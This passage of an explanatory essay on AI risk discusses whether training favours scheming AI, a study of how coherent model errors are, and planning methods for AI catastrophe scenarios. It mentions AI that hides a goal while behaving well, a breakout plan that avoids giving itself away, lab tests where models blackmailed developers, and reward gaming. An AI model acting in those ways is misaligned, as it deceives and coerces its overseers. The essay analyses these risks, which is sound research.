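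Another commenter describes an AI trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. So training can produce a simple unintended goal, and a little more variety in the data can correct it. This is encouraging about ordinary mistakes but less so about schemers, because a schemer would collect the coin wherever the researchers put it.

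The comparison with overfitting shows that training strongly favours some outcomes over others, but not whether it favours schemers. If Bob golfs in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that he doesn't choose his hobbies at random, but very little about where he eats. Refuting an argument for scheming also doesn't by itself bring the probability down to 0.1%. For that, Belrose and Pope need a reason to think scheming unlikely to begin with, or evidence that training works against it. They briefly offer some evidence that training works against it, but this evidence depends on what "simple" means.

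### Simple in which language?

A function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. One example is the function that checks whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A programmer can write it in one line, so it is very simple by program length. But it is as complex as a function can be by sensitivity, which measures how much the output changes when one part of the input does, because changing any digit always changes the answer. Transformers struggle to learn this function, according to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), which proposes another measure of simplicity.

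Belrose and Pope say that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. Scheming looks complex on this measure, because a schemer has to behave well for years and then act very differently in response to some subtle sign that it can get away with it. If complexity is measured by program length instead, "pursue this goal by whatever means work" might be simple. Whether a simplicity bias counts for or against scheming can therefore depend on the measure. Sensitivity to small input changes doesn't settle the question, since a useful assistant also has to respond very differently when someone adds the word "not" to an instruction.

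Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, is the usual theoretical measure of simplicity. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists often ignore. Carlsmith isn't sure that we can ignore it here. If a switch can change the length by 1,000 bits, it could easily reverse a 50-bit difference between two goals.

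To predict which goals a bias towards simplicity would favour, we would need to know which goals are simple for the network itself, and nobody does. Mingard and colleagues used a compression program to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, but Belrose has written that she would be "shocked" if networks' simplicity bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews research that measures simplicity by frequency, sensitivity or the shortest program in a language designed for transformers. It also reports that the bias changes with the activation function, a small formula that the network applies over and over. Even if helpfulness were simpler than some other goal for one network, it might not be for a network with a different design.

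In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate how much of the parameter space around a trained network behaves similarly, which avoids having to choose a programming language. A smaller region means a more complex network, and they find that language models become more complex during training. This is closer to the measure required for the counting argument, but comparing schemers with other models would require examples of both and a reliable way to tell them apart. The method also measures the region around a single network, while the counting argument concerns all the regions that contain schemers.

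### Consistent goals or a hot mess?

Researchers can also look at how today's models fail. An AI with a hidden goal should go wrong in a consistent direction, while an unreliable AI would make different mistakes each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models each task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into bias and variance, as in the bakery example.

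Variance here measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ. Suppose its estimates are 3 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Its mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, and variance accounts for 16 of that, or 64%. The researchers call this share "error-incoherence". At 0% the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 100% its mistakes have no consistent direction.

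The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even among attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained entirely by hard questions taking longer. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

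Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the transformers got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

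Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, Breakout becomes less likely, because it requires a system to carry out a long plan without giving itself away. If each of 200 actions has a 1% chance of ruining the plan, the plan works only 13% of the time. Ten independent attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success, provided the failures alerted no one.

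Averaging several answers also helps. The researchers collected 320 answers to each question from o4-mini and found that doubling the number they averaged halved the variance. An AI can't always do this in the real world, where it may be unable to undo its first attempt. Still, a system that could check its plans against many copies of itself might be much more coherent than these tests suggest.

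The share of error that is incoherent can also rise while the amount of incoherent error falls. If a better model cuts squared bias from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 15, the incoherent share rises from 50% to 75%. All the models date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

More importantly, most of the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers did not look for hidden goals. A schemer could make scattered mistakes in chemistry and still want power. On open-ended safety questions, the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied, and someone with a fixed aim may say different things to different people. The laboratory tests in which models blackmailed developers show that a model can act purposefully against its developers' wishes, at least for a short time, but not that it has one goal that lasts from task to task. So the study's results make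 Breakout somewhat less likely but don't rule out a schemer.

They make Kasirzadeh's accumulation of smaller harms somewhat more likely, since unreliable systems in banks and power grids could cause many accidents without having a goal. Their effect on Drift is harder to judge. Drift doesn't need an AI with a goal, but companies might hand over fewer decisions to systems that behave erratically. Misuse doesn't need an AI with its own goal either, because a person supplies the goal, but an erratic system would be a less useful weapon.

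Hägele and colleagues make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing. They think their own tasks largely avoided this problem. Where it exists, a more capable model may become more reliable and better at getting the reward, until the remaining error comes mostly from the developers' choice of what to reward. That would look like the first failure Christiano described, in which AI gets very good at lowering reported crime. The AI wouldn't need a hidden goal. A simplicity bias might make things worse, because the number of crime reports is probably easier to learn than how safe people are.

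## Should planners prepare for the simplest scenario?

Even if everyone agreed on which AI catastrophe was most likely, a government would still have to decide what to do about it. A probable disaster may do little harm, or there may be no good way to prevent it. The average benefit of a measure against one scenario is:

benefit = probability of the scenario × harm it would do × share of the risk the measure removes

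Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on three scenarios:

- **Blackout:** an AI system that runs a power grid fails.
- **Pandemic:** terrorists use AI to design a virus, manage to make it and release it, and it spreads before anyone notices.
- **War:** hackers use AI to attack an army's computers, the army blames a foreign government, and its retaliation grows into a war.

| | Blackout | Pandemic | War |
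| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 5 million | 20 million |
| Share of the risk the first $10 million removes | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Deaths prevented on average | 200 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

Blackout has the fewest claims and steps, and with these invented numbers it is ten times as probable as Pandemic. But the first $10 million would prevent 25 times as many deaths if the government spent it on Pandemic rather than Blackout.

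The government shouldn't spend everything on Pandemic, because the first money spent on a scenario usually buys the cheapest and most effective measures. If each further $10 million spent on a scenario prevents half as many deaths as the $10 million before it, the best division is $50 million for Pandemic, $40 million for War and $10 million for Blackout, the simplest and most probable scenario.

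Preparing for Blackout does less good here mainly because Blackout kills fewer people, but preparing for the most probable scenario can also do less good when the outcomes are equally bad. If Breakout has a probability of 5% and Drift 4%, and $10 million would remove 1% of the risk of Breakout or 3% of the risk of Drift, the money would do 2.4 times as much good against Drift.

### When one precaution undermines another

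Many measures affect several scenarios, and some of these effects may be harmful, so planners have to add them up. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives this as a reason to consider many scenarios together. Barak describes a conflict between controlling AI and distributing it. If only governments and trusted companies can use the most powerful models, terrorists will find it harder to misuse them. But those few organisations will also gain a great advantage over everyone else, which they could use to take power.

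Suppose catastrophic misuse and a power grab would be equally bad, and such a restriction cuts the probability of misuse from 4% to 2%. If it also raises the probability of a power grab from 3% to 4%, it is worthwhile. If it raises that probability to 6%, it does more harm than good. A planner who thought only about misuse would approve of it in both cases.

A pause in AI development has similar complications. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Barak still thinks governments should consider a pause that they can verify.

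Barak guesses that if AI does turn out very badly, several causes will have combined, as they did before the First World War. In his illustration, job losses turn the American public against AI. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only AI companies and the security services can use the best systems. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. The government meant the restriction to prevent another terrorist attack, but in this story it helps cause a war.

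Barak recommends measures that would help in most scenarios, including research on controlling AI, early detection of viruses, and better AI tools for the people who oversee governments. Research on control may have a drawback, because more obedient AI would also suit the kind of government Barak worries about, one whose AI officials would never leak, resign or refuse to go after its political opponents. That risk makes the oversight tools more important. Early detection of viruses has no equally obvious drawback and would also help in natural pandemics.

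### Can planners trust the probabilities?

All these calculations use guessed probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on such guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

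That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously from person to person. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

We can't decide which forecaster to believe just from their records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under one common scoring rule, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

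Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. It is also hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their prediction that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

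They answer a related objection by putting the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. That may be a good political principle, but it doesn't make a low estimate more reliable than a high one.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, points out that a word like "negligible" also expresses a probability, only less clearly. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users gave a 70% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine 13 days before it happened. That forecast shows that judgement can be useful when there is no obvious set of past cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, but they doubt that the skill carries over to AI catastrophe.

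Leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from using them, either. According to *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012), many users of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios made up their own probabilities, for example by treating all the scenarios as equally likely.

How accurate a probability has to be depends on the decision. In the $100 million example, the first $10 million should go to Pandemic rather than Blackout unless the 2% estimate is more than 25 times too high. But if the estimate for War is more than 2.5 times too low, War should come first. The tournament's 12% and 0.38% differ by a factor of about 32, and a difference that large could reverse either choice.

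### Plans that work in many futures

Robust decision making is a method for planners who can't agree on the probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed it for long-term policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, recommends starting with a proposed policy, whereas planners usually start by trying to agree on what will happen and then look for the best response. Planners then look for conditions in which the proposed policy fails, change it to cope with them, and test it again. They want a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures.

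Imagine a farmer who doesn't know whether the summer will be wet or dry:

| Crop | Income if wet | Income if dry | Most the farmer could lose by choosing wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat | $100,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Sorghum | $20,000 | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| Half of each | $60,000 | $35,000 | $40,000 |

Planting half of each is never the best choice, but it is the most robust. This protection can be expensive. If the farmer had good evidence for a 90% chance of a wet summer, wheat would earn $90,000 on average and the mixture only $57,500. The method is therefore most useful when people don't know the probabilities.

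In 2007 a water agency in Southern California used the method to review a long-term plan that had ignored climate change. As Lempert describes, researchers simulated the plan 200 times, varying the weather, demand and other conditions. Shortages occurred when three things happened together: rain and snow declined by at least 10%, the agency captured less of it as groundwater, and its recycling programme missed its targets. Otherwise the plan did reasonably well. A planner who had tested it only against a drought, the simplest scenario, might have found nothing wrong.

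The analysis suggested that the agency should invest in efficiency immediately if the probability of this combination was above 25%, so the agency didn't need an exact figure. The best estimate was 30%. Because that was only just above the threshold, the researchers and managers designed plans in which the agency would make some investments later, if it saw particular warning signs.

Planners can sometimes choose a strategy without knowing how likely a scenario is. In a study of Israel's energy supply, losing gas from Egypt didn't change the ranking of the four strategies, so ministers didn't need to agree on the probability of that loss.

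*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment comparing scenarios with forecasts. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, and only 5% of the available strategies were robust to the worst cases. Lempert reports that people given scenarios paid more attention to bad outcomes and chose robust strategies more often than people given forecasts. Whether those choices were better depends on how much participants should have been willing to give up in ordinary years to avoid a disaster.

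### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

Researchers look for a policy's weaknesses with a technique called scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described in a 2010 article. It has four steps:

1. Run a computer model of the policy hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
2. Mark every run in which the policy fails to meet its goals.
3. Look for a few conditions that pick out the failures. A commonly used program starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts away those at the edge of the range for one condition, so that failures make up more and more of what is left.
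4. Score the resulting scenario and compare it with others.

In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant (2009) defines three measures for the last step. Coverage is the share of all failures that the scenario includes. Density is the share of runs in the scenario that are failures. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the result, and it falls as the number of conditions or separate scenarios grows.

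In an example Lempert gives, researchers modeled the cost of limiting greenhouse gases in the United States under 384 combinations of assumptions about low-carbon technologies and marked the runs in which costs were very high. The table shows three scenarios they could choose from. Carbon capture means trapping carbon dioxide before it reaches the air and storing it.

| Technologies that make too little progress | Coverage | Density |
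| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon capture | 100% | 40% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 81% | 65% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 58% | 94% |

The simplest scenario here has only one condition. It has the best coverage, since it includes every failure, but the worst density, since 60% of its runs are false alarms. Each extra condition excludes some runs, so the scenario with three conditions has few false alarms but misses 42% of the failures.

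Simplicity reduces coverage when planners keep only one short scenario. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis from Bryant and Lempert's article, which used 882 runs of a biomass energy model. The policy failed in 89 of them. A scenario with three conditions included 95 runs, 68 of them failures, so it covered 76% of all failures. The program then searched for a second scenario among the other 21 failures but found none that met its standard. Planners who prepared only for the first scenario would overlook almost a quarter of the known failures.

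People in this field prefer three conditions to six because a shorter scenario is easier to understand and remember, not because it is more likely to be true. Bryant says that the three measures usually conflict and that no general formula can balance them, so decision-makers have to choose. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments in which users also preferred more accurate scenarios.

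These scores describe a model's runs, which may be very different from the real world. A density of 40% doesn't mean the policy has a 40% chance of failing under those conditions, because the researchers may have included improbable assumptions as often as probable ones. The runs also can't include a cause of failure that the model leaves out.

This is a serious limitation for AI, because nobody has a good model of a takeover or of gradual disempowerment. A government could still follow the procedure without the scores. For example, it could ask experts who disagree about AI to describe the conditions in which a proposed licensing law for powerful models would fail.

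### Simple scenarios in public

Simple scenarios are also useful when many people have to act together. An office's fire plan usually names one meeting point, although a fire could start in many ways. People can remember a single meeting point in an emergency, and managers can check there who is missing. A plan with a different meeting point for each kind of fire might be better in theory, but it would fail if half the staff went to the wrong place.

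A short scenario is also easier for opponents to check. In 2007, researchers used scenario discovery to find the conditions in which a proposed American law on terrorism insurance would fail to save taxpayers money. Lempert recounts that a supporter quoted the study's implications in the Senate. Opponents called the analysis "insidious" but didn't dispute the choice of scenarios.

A short description can hide disagreement, though. In one government-sponsored exercise, participants formed three groups that interpreted the same scenario framework in contradictory ways, and each group published its own report. Similarly, people might all agree to prevent an "AI takeover" and discover only later that some meant a single rogue system and others a gradual transfer of decisions to many systems.

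A familiar image of disaster can also keep planners from considering others. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, an American commission warned of terrorism on that scale. It had surveyed 20 national security scenario studies and found that all of them covered extensions of existing concerns rather than surprises. A government that imagines AI catastrophe only as a rogue system escaping from a laboratory might likewise spend its whole budget on securing laboratories, which would do little to stop a terrorist from using a model that anyone can download.

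The fire plan avoids this problem because leaving the building is the right response to almost any fire. Finding one response that suits every AI catastrophe is much harder, because a measure against one can make another more likely.
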